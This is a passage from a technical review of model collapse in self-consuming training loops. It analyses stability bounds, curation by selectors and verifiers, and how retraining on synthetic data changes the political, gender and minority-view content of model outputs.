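The paper's central quantity, *recursive stability*, measures how much a single human example can change the loop's outputs. Its parameter γ is the largest possible distance between the outputs of two loops run for t rounds from original datasets that differ in one example. If γ is small, no single example can change the outputs much. This is a weaker property than the other senses of "stable", since a loop that always ended at the same wrong model would have γ = 0.

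Fu and colleagues use γ to bound a gap, the difference between a model's average loss on the true distribution and its average loss on its mixed training set. Leaving out constants, the bound is the sum of four terms:

- γ·h·log(nh), the sensitivity of the loop to single examples;
- 1/√n, ordinary sampling error;
- β·(log n + h·√((1 − h)n)), where β measures how much one training example can change the model trained in the last round;
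- D·[1 − (1 − h)^t]/h, where D is the total variation distance between a round's training mixture and what the new model generates.

The last term describes how errors accumulate. If the real share stays constant, their total never exceeds D/h, as in the earlier calculation for a loop that adds the same small error in every round.

For diffusion models and for image generators trained against a second network, Fu and colleagues cite results in which D falls in proportion to n^(−1/4). For any constant real share h, the gap therefore shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, but very slowly. Cutting the real share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent raises D/h tenfold, and offsetting that takes 10,000 times as much data. If D stopped shrinking, the bound would level off above zero, as in *Strong Model Collapse*. A small gap also doesn't guarantee a small error, because a model can do equally badly on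 its training data and on real data.

### Depth and the real share in transformers

Fu and colleagues apply the framework to transformers, but only to in-context learning, in which a model answers a new question using examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The transformer labels new questions, and some of its answers join the original examples in the next prompt. Because this loop doesn't retrain the model, the result doesn't directly apply to the other loops.

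For a transformer with L layers, they prove that

γ ≲ (1 − h)^t · K^((t+1)L)/(2n + 1), with K = (1 + 2B)·e^(2B),

where B is an upper limit on the size of the attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly the model connects one part of the prompt with another. Each layer can amplify a small difference by up to K, so a pass through the network can amplify it by K^L. Mixing in the original examples reduces it by 1 − h. The bound stays under control over many rounds if the reduction at least offsets the amplification, which requires

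h ≥ 1 − K^(−L).

This share doesn't depend on the number of rounds, which is why Fu and colleagues write that a constant proportion of real data is enough. They don't work out the constant, but it follows from the formula.

| Limit on attention weights, B | 1 layer | 6 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 21% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 | 95% | above 99.9999% | above 99.9999% |

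Fu and colleagues point out that experiments on retraining often use models with about six layers, and that layer normalisation limits the size of the weights. Yet with B = 1, the bound for six layers allows only about one synthetic example in 119 million. These shares are sufficient conditions, and the amplification factor assumes that every layer magnifies the difference as much as possible. Like the two-thirds figure of Bertrand and colleagues, they reflect the method of proof more than the behaviour of transformers. The main text of Fu and colleagues' paper reports no experiments that could show how much less strict the real requirement is than the bound.

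The same framework gives a far lower figure for a simpler model, two bell-shaped clusters of points. Fu and colleagues conclude that a constant human share such as 10 per cent is enough there. The multiplier in their bound is 1/h, where h is the human share, so a 10 per cent share makes it 10, and any other positive constant would also keep it finite. Depth matters for the transformer because its layers can magnify a difference, which computing a mean or a variance from the data does not do.

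They also analyse a pool that keeps the synthetic data from every round. Their error bound has one term that grows with the amount of synthetic data and one that shrinks, so some intermediate amount is best. This amount rises as the original real dataset gets smaller, which agrees with the fine-tuning experiments of Kazdan and colleagues. But the bound contains the factorial of the number of rounds, about 3.6 million after ten, so it cannot be used to estimate the best amount in practice.

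### What each paper assumes about the model class

The basic regression in *Strong Model Collapse* fits a linear model to linear data, so with enough purely real data the error would go to zero. The error floor comes entirely from the synthetic examples, and better architecture or longer training would not remove it. The network with random combinations has limited size, so it has some error even on real data, and synthetic data adds to it.

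Fu and colleagues assume that D is about the same size in every round, and their conclusion that the gap vanishes also requires D to shrink as the dataset grows. They don't assume that the model class contains the true distribution, and they avoid the local curvature conditions that Bertrand and colleagues need, but the requirement that D shrink is also strong. If the class can't reproduce its training mixture, or if sampling favours typical output, a fixed distance remains between the model and the mixture however much data there is.

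## Loops in which people or reward models select the outputs

The theorems so far assume that a model's outputs enter the next training set unfiltered. In practice, people or programs often select among them first, which is called curation. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures per request, users enlarge the one they like, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged pictures. Developers of language models screen outputs with grammar checkers or a second model as judge. Curation stops an ideal loop from returning to the human distribution, as it otherwise would with any positive share of human data. The loop settles at a different distribution instead, and the share of human data determines how far it ends up from the human one.

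### One output chosen from several

Ferbach and colleagues describe curation as a choice among K candidates that the current model generates. A selector picks candidate x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r(x) measures how much the selector likes it. The next model trains on the picks. In the population limit, and if the model can represent any distribution, the next model reproduces the distribution of the picks:

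p(t+1)(x) = p(t)(x)·H(x).

H(x) is K times the average chance that x wins against K − 1 other candidates. It is above 1 for outputs that the selector prefers to typical ones, and it can't exceed K because the chance of winning is at most 1.

If the loop uses no human data after the first model, the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K)·Var(e^r)/e^(r*),

where r* is the highest reward within the first model's reach. The gain depends on the variance because a selector can raise the average only while the candidates differ in reward. The average can't exceed e^(r*), so all the gains together are finite and the variance must go to zero. The loop therefore ends with outputs that all have the maximum reward.

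A second theorem shows that if the first model gives the top-scoring outputs a positive probability, the loop converges to the first model's distribution restricted to those outputs. Outputs tied for the top score keep their original proportions, and all others disappear, even those that score only slightly lower. In the image experiments of Ferbach and colleagues, variety fell but precision, a measure of image quality, rose.

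### Selection as preference optimisation

With many candidates, H(x) approaches e^r(x) divided by its average. Each round then multiplies the probability of every output by e^r(x) and rescales, so after t rounds

p(t)(x) ∝ p(0)(x)·e^(t·r(x)).

This is also the solution to a standard problem in post-training, the stage that adapts a language model to what people want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The optimum is proportional to p(0)(x)·e^(r(x)/β). As Ferbach and colleagues point out, t rounds of curated retraining therefore give the same result as RLHF with β = 1/t. For example, ten rounds in which users pick their favourites have the same effect as one optimisation with β = 0.1, without anyone fitting a reward model.

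The equivalence also implies that ordinary post-training can select strongly. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) calculates that RLHF raises a population's preferences to the power 1/β, which it gives as 10 or 100. If 60 per cent of people prefer one of two answers and the starting model gives both equally often, a model trained with 1/β at 10 gives the majority's answer 98 per cent of the time.

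The starting model causes a separate distortion. With β = 1, the trained probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times the preference for it. If the starting model gives an answer 1 per cent of the time and 60 per cent of people prefer it to the alternative, the trained model gives it only 1.5 per cent of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse", in which a model discards minority opinions, and reports it in experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

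### The new resting point

Ferbach and colleagues then mix human data back in, so that a fraction h of each round's training data comes from the human distribution P* and the rest from the selector's picks:

p(t+1)(x) = h·P*(x) + (1 − h)·p(t)(x)·H(x).

Suppose the model starts out matching the human distribution P* exactly. Selection shifts the synthetic data towards higher rewards, so the next model moves away from P*. The model stays at P* only if everything people write has the same reward. The stability theorem from Ferbach and colleagues, which lowered the two-thirds threshold for loops without selection, therefore does not carry over to loops with selection.

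They prove two weaker results for the mixed loop. Theorem 2.3 shows that the average of e^r stays above its level in human data, by at least

h²(1 − h)·((K − 1)/K)·Var(e^r)/e^(r*),

with the variance taken over human data. This guaranteed gain is largest at h = 2/3, but that is no reason to prefer a two-thirds share. The actual gain can be much larger than the guaranteed one, especially when h is small.

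Theorem 2.4 limits the drift. In terms of the real share, it applies if h is above (K − 1)/K, and it then bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the human distribution by

log[h/(1 − K(1 − h))].

The required share of human data is 50 per cent with two candidates, 75 per cent with four (the number Midjourney offers) and 95 per cent with twenty. The proof shows that no output ever becomes more than h/(1 − K(1 − h)) times as common as it is in the human data, where h is the human share and K is the number of candidates. With four candidates and 80 per cent human data, an output can become at most four times as common.

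Unlike the two-thirds figure, this threshold reflects something that can happen. Consider a very rare kind of output that always wins. With K candidates per comparison, the fraction of comparisons it appears in is about K times its share of the model's output, so its share of the next training set is about (1 − h)·K times as large. That share grows from round to round if (1 − h)·K is above 1, which means h is below (K − 1)/K. With four candidates and half human data, it doubles each round at first. An output that makes up one in a million human texts would reach about 40 per cent of the model's output after twenty rounds and settle at about 46 per cent. Weaker preferences require less human data to prevent this growth. If the selector is only twice as likely to pick the rare output as any other candidate, a human share above 37.5 per cent is enough with four candidates.

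The mixing formula also gives a guarantee that holds for any K and any strength of preference. The human data contributes h·P*(x) in every round, so no output's share can fall below h times its share in human data. Selection can therefore raise the share of any kind of output by at most 1 − h. A viewpoint keeps at least half of its share in human data if half the training data is human, but may lose up to 90 per cent of that share if only 10 per cent is.

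### A minority view under selection

This example applies Ferbach and colleagues' mixing formula with a large K, but does not come from their paper. Suppose 10 per cent of people hold a certain view, and a text that expresses it has half the selection weight of any other text. In a choice between one text of each kind, the minority text is selected one time in three.

Without human data, each round halves the odds of the view. It falls from 10 per cent to 5.3 per cent after one round, 0.35 per cent after five and 0.01 per cent after ten. With human data, let m be the view's current share of the model's output. Its share among the selector's picks is 0.5m/(0.5m + 1 − m) = m/(2 − m), so the loop settles where

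m = h·10% + (1 − h)·m/(2 − m).

The table gives the solutions, along with those for a milder selector that gives the view nine-tenths of the weight of other texts.

| Real share h | No selection | Nine-tenths as favoured | Half as favoured | Lowest possible under any selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9.9% | 9.5% | 9% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.2% | 6.7% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.4% | 1.8% | 1% |

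Without selection, the view returns to 10 per cent at any positive real share and h affects only the speed, whereas with selection h affects the value at which the view settles. The loop is stable in every cell of the table, in that it converges to a fixed point, so a test for stability alone would pass every cell.

The fraction of a rare view that survives is approximately h/(1 − (1 − h)s), where s is the view's selection weight relative to other texts. The same formula gave the variance that survives when a model's sampling favours typical output.

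A developer can also use the formula in reverse to find the share of real data, h, that keeps a view above a chosen level. With the selector that halves the view's weight, the view stays at 9 per cent or more if h is at least 81 per cent, and at 5 per cent or more if h is at least 33 per cent. The view's share changes smoothly with h, so neither number is a mathematical threshold, and someone has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

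Fewer candidates make the selector weaker. If it compares only two texts at a time, the view settles at 7.6 per cent with half human data and 2.5 per cent with a tenth. At h = 10 per cent and a large K, the view falls to 2.0 per cent within five rounds, whereas the sampling errors discussed earlier can take hundreds of rounds to remove a view this common.

A growing pool does not solve the problem. If the developer keeps the original human batch and adds an equally large batch of selected output in every round, the view's share falls to 3.7 per cent by the tenth model and 1.2 per cent by the hundredth, and tends to zero. Selection distorts every new batch in the same direction, as does sampling that favours typical output.

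These figures assume unlimited samples. With finite ones, the view's share also fluctuates around them.

### Bias amplification on CIFAR-10

Ferbach and colleagues tested selection on a flow model pretrained on CIFAR-10. In each round the model generated 50,000 pictures, and the experimenters kept 2,500. The reward came from VGG11, an image classifier that identifies 92.39 per cent of the test pictures correctly.

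In the first test, the reward was 5 times the probability that the classifier gave to "airplane". A picture with a probability of 1 therefore had e⁵, or about 148, times the selection weight of a picture with a probability of 0. Over ten rounds the output collapsed to planes, as the theory predicts.

The reward in the second test was 15 times the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. The class proportions still grew steadily more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some kinds of object than others. With a multiplier of 15, a picture that the classifier rates as 95 per cent certain has a little under half the selection weight of one that it rates as fully certain, about the same disadvantage as the minority view had above. Three independent runs gave similar curves. Precision rose in this test too, so individual pictures probably did not get worse.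 FID rose sharply, which the researchers attribute mostly to the unequal classes.

This is the most worrying result for using quality filters on opinionated text. A filter with no preference about content can still change the mix of content if its scores happen to differ between groups. Ferbach and colleagues warn that people who curate public datasets are often unrepresentative, and cite the documentation of one image collection whose raters came mostly from Western, educated and rich backgrounds.

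With a synthetic-to-real ratio of 1/2 (h = 2/3), the ten classes stayed roughly equal and the reward rose a little before levelling off. Keeping 2,500 of 50,000 pictures suggests about twenty candidates for each pick. For K = 20, Theorem 2.4 requires at least 95 per cent real data, so the run probably fell outside the theorem's conditions. The simpler guarantee still applies and keeps every class above 6.7 per cent in the ideal loop. Part of the observed balance therefore comes directly from the balanced real photographs that made up two-thirds of the mix.

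### Selectors who disagree

The analysis so far uses a single reward, but people's preferences differ. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) alternate between two rewards, using the first for a fraction q of the selections. They assume that each reward scores its own group of outputs highest and that the share of outputs outside both groups shrinks in every round. They prove that the loop can then keep both groups without any human data. If each reward scores the other's group very low, the first group's share of the output tends to q.

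The last condition matters for minorities. Take the large-K version of their update rule, and suppose that 10 per cent of the selectors prefer a minority view while the other 90 per cent prefer the majority's. Each side gives the opposing view a fraction κ of the weight it gives its own. The minority view survives only if κ is below q/(1 − q), which is 1/9 here, and its share then settles at

(q(1 + κ) − κ)/(1 − κ).

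The minority view keeps 9.2 per cent at κ = 1/100 and 5.8 per cent at κ = 1/20. Proportional representation among selectors is not enough to preserve it when their preferences are moderate. If each side favours its own view by only two to one, the minority view disappears. Simulations by Falahati and colleagues with two clusters of points support this. When the points that the two rewards scored highest were close together, the model collapsed to a compromise between them.

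They also reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with rewards for different classes. They measured variety by the entropy of the class shares, which is 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common and 0 if only one remains.

| Rewards | Class entropy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.032 | 100.0 |
| Two, used equally often | 1.098 | 77.6 |
| Five, used equally often | 1.687 | 35.9 |
| Two, one of them used 40% of the time | 0.791 | 80.2 |
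| Two, one of them used 30% of the time | 0.036 | 83.2 |

With one reward, more than 99 per cent of the pictures belonged to a single class. With five rewards, the pictures were about as varied as 5.4 equally common classes, so much of the variety of the original ten classes was still lost. Selection by several groups preserves what at least one of them favours, but human data also preserves the rest of what people produce.

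The last row conflicts with the theory. A preference that decides 30 per cent of the picks should keep about 30 per cent of the output, which would give an entropy of at least 0.61. The measured value means that almost all the output came from one class. The theorem assumes very large K and exact retraining, and a real network apparently departs from those assumptions enough to eliminate the less frequent preference.

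*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers selectors who act in bad faith, such as people a company pays to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. The average reward still rises if these saboteurs' rewards correlate positively with those of genuine users, but this is not guaranteed if the correlation is negative. With real data added, the average of e^r has a lower bound that can be as much as φ·|C|/h below the human level, where φ is the fraction of saboteurs and C is the most negative covariance between the two groups' values of e^r.

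Wei and Zhang conclude that real data alone is not enough of a defence, which is right if the aim is to satisfy users better than the original data did. But real data does limit the damage, because saboteurs can influence only the synthetic part. In the ideal loop, at least a fraction h of the output always follows the human distribution.

### A verifier in place of human data

Selection can also help if the selector knows something that the model doesn't. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace the human data in later rounds with a verifier, which may be a person or a better model, that accepts or rejects each synthetic example. The next model trains only on the accepted examples. The real share is zero after the first round, but the verdicts still add outside information. They chose yes-or-no verdicts because these are cheaper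 to collect and less noisy than detailed corrections.

Their theory concerns linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients, which they call its knowledge center, and accepts an example if the response is close enough to what that estimate predicts. They prove that one round of filtering reduces the variance of the model's error but may add a bias. Over many rounds, the model converges to the verifier's center, provided the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster but to the same center.

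Estimating the mean of a bell curve with standard deviation σ shows the size of both effects. Suppose the verifier accepts numbers within 2σ of its own estimate of the mean, and that estimate is correct. It then accepts 95 per cent of genuine data, which seems lenient. But when the model's mean is slightly off, the mean of the accepted numbers is off by only 77 per cent as much. Each round therefore removes 23 per cent of the error, as much as a loop with 23 per cent fresh human data and unlimited samples.

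Now suppose the verifier's estimate is wrong by 0.1σ. With unlimited synthetic data, the first round still lowers the expected squared error if the developer started with fewer than about 780 real examples. But the loop ends 0.1σ from the truth, which is as inaccurate as a model trained once on 100 real examples. For a developer who starts with 500 real examples, the squared error falls by about 15 per cent in the first round and later rises to five times its starting value. Stopping early would keep the gain, but the developer would need another source of truth to know when to stop.

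A verifier that rejects errors in only one direction is even worse. Yi and colleagues prove for the bell curve that if the verifier rejects only numbers above some limit, the mean keeps falling and never settles. For instance, a filter that removed only overlong answers could keep shortening answers indefinitely.

The theory holds the noise fixed at its true level, so it leaves out the loss of variety. If the bell-curve model also re-estimated its spread, the accepted numbers would have 77 per cent of the true variance after one round and 56 per cent after four. A verifier can therefore keep a model accurate on average while unusual examples disappear.

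The experiments used a generator of handwritten digits that started from only 500 real MNIST images. A verifier network was trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and the researchers kept the 10 per cent of pictures per digit that it rated most realistic. FID improved rapidly and then levelled off, with a best value of 21.17 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.56 for the same kind of generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, quality deteriorated badly. With verifiers trained on fewer images, quality levelled off earlier or declined.

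The best verifier had trained on all 60,000 real images, so this loop still relied on human data, using 500 images directly and the rest through the verifier. A developer who owned all the images would have done better to train on them. When the first generator had already seen all 60,000, filtering prevented collapse but did not improve FID. The generator's likelihood-based loss also diverged from FID. It improved for roughly 10 to 15 rounds, then worsened, and ended at about 111 after 50 rounds, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. The researchers attribute this to the verifier, which disproportionately rejected digits that were harder to generate.

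For text, they fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M to summarise news articles. In each of 15 rounds they kept the 12.5 per cent of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written reference summaries. The score on test articles rose and then stabilised, while an unfiltered loop showed no lasting gain. Here, too, the human text influenced the model through the selection, because the filter needed a reference summary for every article.

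Both tests had an external standard, the real digits in one and the reference summaries in the other. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes a single true model, which may not exist for natural language. A verifier judging contested opinions would have no such truth to approximate, and by their theorem the model would converge to the verifier's own position.

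## Tests on political, demographic and moral content

A retraining loop is mathematically stable if it settles at any fixed point, however much the spread of opinion has changed. An experiment to find how much human data preserves that spread would have to vary the share of real data, h, retrain for more than one round and measure the opinions in the output. Existing studies each do only part of this.

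### Tweets and other short texts over twenty rounds

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, come closest. Their first model trains on 8,000 human texts and then writes new ones. Each round adds 4,000 texts to a pool, some by the latest model and the rest newly sampled human texts. The next model trains on 4,000 texts drawn from the pool, starting from a fresh pretrained model rather than from its predecessor. The pretrained model is picked from four small ones (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM-1.7B and Falcon3-1B). The chain therefore combines fresh human data, accumulation and a fixed training-set size.

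The researchers varied the human share of each new batch in a collection of ordinary tweets. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger language model, rate the quality of the output, and they measured its variety by the average dissimilarity between texts. When 15/16 of each batch (94 per cent) was human, neither score changed much over 20 rounds. The losses were larger at a human share of 7/8, larger again at 3/4, and about equally large at every share of one-half or below.

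This is a much higher requirement than in the convergence theorems, where any fixed share of human data above zero is enough. Those theorems assume sampling from the model's full distribution, whereas sampling here excluded every next token less than a fifth as likely as the most likely one. Twenty rounds also give a growing pool little time to recover when most of each batch is synthetic.

The result also depended on the kind of text. One Reddit collection lost both quality and variety, while another Reddit collection and a set of senators' tweets lost little of either. With Wikipedia paragraphs, the largest losses came at intermediate shares of human data. Kovač and colleagues suspect that models learn more readily from synthetic text, which resembles what they already produce. At intermediate shares, a model would then largely ignore the human text and have fewer synthetic examples to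 learn from. A toy simulation with this preference for synthetic text built in reproduced the pattern.

In models trained on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia together, the properties of one source's human text rarely predicted the losses in another. Only 3 of the 21 significant effects were between different sources. A share of human data that works for encyclopedia articles may therefore be a poor guide to the share needed for political posts.

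### The political lean of senators' tweets

The political test used 94,878 tweets that United States senators posted in 2021. The same Llama judge scored each tweet from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right), with 50 as neutral, and marked non-political tweets separately. Kovač and colleagues divided the tweets into left-wing and right-wing parts and built five human datasets, with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent left-wing tweets. They ran a chain of 20 models on each dataset and scored 250 generated tweets per round.

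The paper plots the results without listing the numbers. The average lean of the output moved as follows.

| Average lean of the human tweets | Average lean of the output in the last round |
|---|---|
| Far left | left, but closer to neutral |
| Moderately left | further left than the human tweets |
| Moderately right | left of neutral |
| Far right | right, but closer to neutral |

The shift is larger when the human tweets are more extreme. Kovač and colleagues describe the table as three regimes, in which the loop reduces, amplifies or reverses the original bias. All three could arise if every chain drifts towards the same point slightly left of neutral. This drift would reduce an extreme lean on either side, move a mildly right-wing chain across the middle and move a mildly left-wing one further left.

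The average shows only part of the change. The proportion of neutral tweets grew from round to round, while the proportions of extreme left-wing and extreme right-wing tweets fell and more moderate partisan tweets kept roughly their original share. Non-political tweets increased only slightly, so the models were still writing about politics but taking fewer strong positions. A chain that started with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing tweets could keep an average near 50 while the extremes on both sides disappeared. When the researchers left neutral tweets out of the average, the drift to the left was more pronounced.

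Other chains used the same base model in every round, for example 20 separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B. These behaved much like the mixed chains, so the drift does not come from mixing models. Falcon3-1B drifted slightly more to the left than the others and Llama-3.2-1B slightly less.

The apparent move towards political neutrality could come from the judge. Kovač and colleagues checked the judge's quality scores against human ratings but describe no such check for its political scores. If the judge scores bland text near 50, some loss of detail would look like a move towards neutrality. Kovač and colleagues also note that the test covers only American politics, in English, with models of one to two billion parameters.

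Other work, including a study by Wang and colleagues, has found that retraining amplifies bias. Kovač and colleagues cite that study and warn that research on a single dataset could conclude that retraining either amplifies or reduces bias, depending on the dataset.

### The share of human tweets

The political runs varied the mix of left and right in the human tweets, not the share of human tweets in the training data (h). The paper does not state h, but the number of tweets gives a rough upper limit. If the left and right sets are about equal in size, each holds some 47,000 tweets. The first model uses 8,000 of them, and each of the next 19 rounds needs 4,000·h. A chain that drew on only one side would therefore run out of new tweets if h were much above one-half.

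The missing number matters because the end point of a drift like this depends on h. Suppose that each fine-tuned model takes 95 per cent of its lean from its training data and 5 per cent from its pretrained weights. In the long run, the pretrained lean then has a weight of

a/(a + h(1 − a)), with a = 0.05,

in the output, and the human tweets have the rest. Let the pretrained lean be 40 and the average human lean 55, mildly right of neutral. The output settles at 54.2 with 90 per cent human data, 53.6 with 50 per cent and 49.8 with 10 per cent. The 5 per cent and the 40 are invented for the example, but they show that the same loop could preserve a mild right-wing lean at one real share and reverse it at another. The political experiment can't show at which share, if any, the reversal stops.

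### Gender labels and toxic text

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, varied the share of human-labeled data and measured a social bias over many rounds of retraining. In their example, a model tags photographs. Some users tag new pictures by hand, others accept the model's tags, and the next model trains on all the pictures so far. If each round adds m pictures with human labels and k with model labels, the human-labeled share of the batch is h = m/(m + k).

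Their theorem concerns a bias statistic, such as the fraction of cooking pictures labelled female. They call a training method consistently calibrated if the model's predictions differ from its training data on this statistic by at most δ. The model's bias then exceeds the human level by at most δ/h, the same limit as for any loop that adds a constant error each round. The theorem assumes that δ does not increase as the dataset grows.

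The size of δ depends on how the model chooses its answers. Taori and Hashimoto consider hypothetical photographs of female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always gives the most likely label calls them all nurses and is right 67 per cent of the time. A model that picks labels at random in the original proportions labels one-third of them doctors but is right only 56 per cent of the time. A developer who selects for accuracy would therefore choose the model that labels none of them doctors.

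One test of the theorem used pictures in ten classes, with the share of dogs set to half. The pool grew from 50,000 to 500,000 pictures over 90 rounds. The fraction that the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points at h = 20 per cent and by 0.3 points at h = 50 per cent. Accuracy improved in both runs because the dataset was growing, even though the bias got worse.

The test on gender went much worse. The imSitu collection contains photographs labelled with an activity, such as cooking, and with who is doing it. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities for which 60 to 80 per cent of the human labels are female. They started with 20,000 photographs and added 5,000 per round.

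| Stage | Fraction labelled female |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 70% |
| First model, trained on human labels only | 90% |
| After 16 rounds, h = 50% | 95% |
| After 16 rounds, h = 20% | 97% |

In activities that the human labels show as mostly male, the female fraction fell below 10 per cent. Raising the share of human labels from 20 to 50 per cent changed the final distortion by only two points. Of the 25 to 27 points of distortion at the end, 20 were present before any retraining, so no share of human labels in later rounds would have prevented them. The bound δ/h gives no protection either, because with δ at about 20 points and h = 50 per cent it is 40 points, and the human level is only 30 points below 100 per cent.

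Taori and Hashimoto also fine-tuned GPT-2 to complete sentences from the web, some of them toxic. Each round started again from the pretrained weights, and the model wrote 80 per cent of the new examples. A classifier rated 23 per cent of the human data as toxic, but only 14.5 per cent of the first model's completions. After 13 rounds the figure was still 14.5 per cent when the model sampled from its more probable words, and 11.5 per cent when it searched for the most probable completion. With sampling, the rate looks stable, but the first model had already cut it by more than a third. A model could lose an unpopular opinion in the same way. The researchers report the same contrast between the two ways of generating text in further runs with different numbers of human and model examples.

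### Groups that disappear from generated faces

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained chains of image generators, each on pictures from its predecessor, and tracked which groups of people remained in the output. They also trained a chain of classifiers on the generated pictures. They used coloured digits, with colour standing in for a social group, and two collections of faces, CelebA and FairFace. The digit chains ran for 40 rounds and the face chains for 5 to 10.

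With no real data, the minority gender group in CelebA fell to 0 per cent of the generated faces. FairFace kept its balance of groups, although its pictures deteriorated badly. In one digit dataset the two colour groups kept about equal shares, while in the other a single combination of group and class grew to 60 per cent of the output. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which group will dominate. A test that finds no loss for one group or dataset is therefore weak evidence about others.

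In Wyllie and colleagues' simulations, real data slowed the decline. They mainly compared all-synthetic training with an even mixture (h = 1/2), and when they tried other shares, accuracy fell faster as the synthetic share rose. But the real half also changed from round to round, because they simulated people who leave when a system serves them badly. If the latest classifier rarely gave a group the favourable label, the next round's real data contained fewer favourable examples from that group, so the model's bias entered the human data too. The convergence theorems assume that the human distribution stays fixed, and a share of human data that is enough under that assumption may not be enough if people from a minority stop contributing.

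They also tried to correct the mix directly, with a method that fills each training batch from a somewhat larger sample and aims for equal numbers of every combination of group and label. It preserved the balance better in chains without real data, but had much less effect when half of the data was real. The method needs a group label for every example and a target for every group. Equal numbers are a convenient target in an experiment, but there is no agreed target for political positions.

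*Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) describes hundreds of similar experiments that measured fairness over rounds of retraining on coloured digits and photographs of objects. Neither study involves text, so neither can show how retraining affects opinions.

### Gender stereotypes in biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested a closer match to opinionated text in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They retrained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, for five rounds on professional biographies. The human collection contained 27,752 biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. For each profession, they measured the gap between how often the model recognised it correctly in men's biographies and in women's, then combined the gaps into one figure.

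The researchers generated text in two ways. In one, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography, and both the opening and the continuation went into the next training set. On average, people had written about 48 per cent of the tokens in these texts. In the other, the model wrote complete biographies after seeing three human examples, and the training text was entirely synthetic. Some loops started each round from the same base model, while others continued from the previous round's model.

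| Loop | Human share of tokens | Gender gap, start → round 5 | Perplexity | Score on MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same start each round | 48% | 13.2 → 17.9 | 16.1 → 15.6 | 42.1 → 39.1 |
| Same start each round | 0 | 13.2 → 18.9 | 16.1 → 14.3 | 42.1 → 37.3 |
| Continued training | 48% | 13.2 → 19.4 | 16.1 → 10.6 | 42.1 → 32.1 |
| Continued training | 0 | 13.2 → 13.5 | 16.1 → 11.3 | 42.1 → 24.6 |

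The gender gap widened in three of the four loops. In the continued loop with 48 per cent human tokens, the model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female ones at the start and 43 points less after five rounds. In the fourth loop, the gap rose to 18.8 points by the second round and then shrank, probably because the model had become worse at recognising everyone.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The perplexity figures are weak support for this because they come from each round's own training data. Synthetic text is more predictable than human text, so perplexity can fall while the model gets worse at predicting human text. The knowledge scores also weaken the conclusion, because they fell by 10 points or more in the continued loops. The best evidence is the first round of the loop that restarted with 48 per cent human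 tokens, where the bias gap rose from 13.2 to 17.5 and the knowledge score did not change. In later rounds of that loop the gap moved between 14 and 18, so some of the rise may be noise.

The experiment doesn't show what share of human data is required. The researchers varied the length of the human opening when they compared generated with human text, but kept it at 30 tokens in the runs that measured bias. The values of 48 per cent and zero were used with different ways of generating text, so the difference between them can't be attributed to the human share.

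### How an average can miss a rare position

Perplexity barely changes when a model loses rare words, and it can change even less when a model loses a rare position. Suppose that 1 per cent of human texts on some issue take a certain position, that each text has 100 tokens, and that a single word settles the position. If a model chooses that word a thousand times too rarely but predicts everything else as well as before, its average loss on human text rises by about 0.06 per text, or 0.0006 per token. This raises a perplexity of 34 to 34.02. If the model only halves the position's share, perplexity rises to 34.0007. Real texts express a position in more than one word, so the true effect would be larger, but it could still be too small to see on a loss curve. The share of human data needed to keep the loss curve flat may therefore be far smaller than the share needed to preserve the position.

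A finite sample of human texts can also leave out a rare position, and so can the original dataset in a growing pool. If one text in 1,000 expresses the position, raising the human-written share of a 4,000-text batch from 1/4 to 1/2 lowers the chance of missing it from 37 to 14 per cent. Keeping old texts in a growing pool helps, although a model with a fixed training budget trains on only a sample of them. Wyllie and colleagues similarly argue that their generators lost faces sooner than simple digits because a small sample represents a varied collection less well than a uniform one.

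A developer needs about 25,000 human texts to get the position's share accurate to within about a fifth (one standard error), which is 2.5 per cent of a training set of a million texts and 25 per cent of a set of 100,000. For rare positions, the number of human texts matters more than their share of the training set, as it did for the error of the growing pool.

The same limit applies to measurement. Kovač and colleagues scored samples of 250 texts, and 78 per cent of samples that size would contain no example of this position even if the model were perfectly faithful. Their test can detect a drift in the average lean or the decline of a large group of tweets, but not the loss of a position this rare.

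### Mixtures of opinion without a loop

Studies of how training data shapes a model's values use tools that the retraining studies lack. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes training sets in which a fixed proportion of the answers, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, reflects the opinion of one of two groups. The main experiments train three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on these sets, and in further tests smaller models learn from the trained Llama models. The proportion does not measure how much of the data people wrote.

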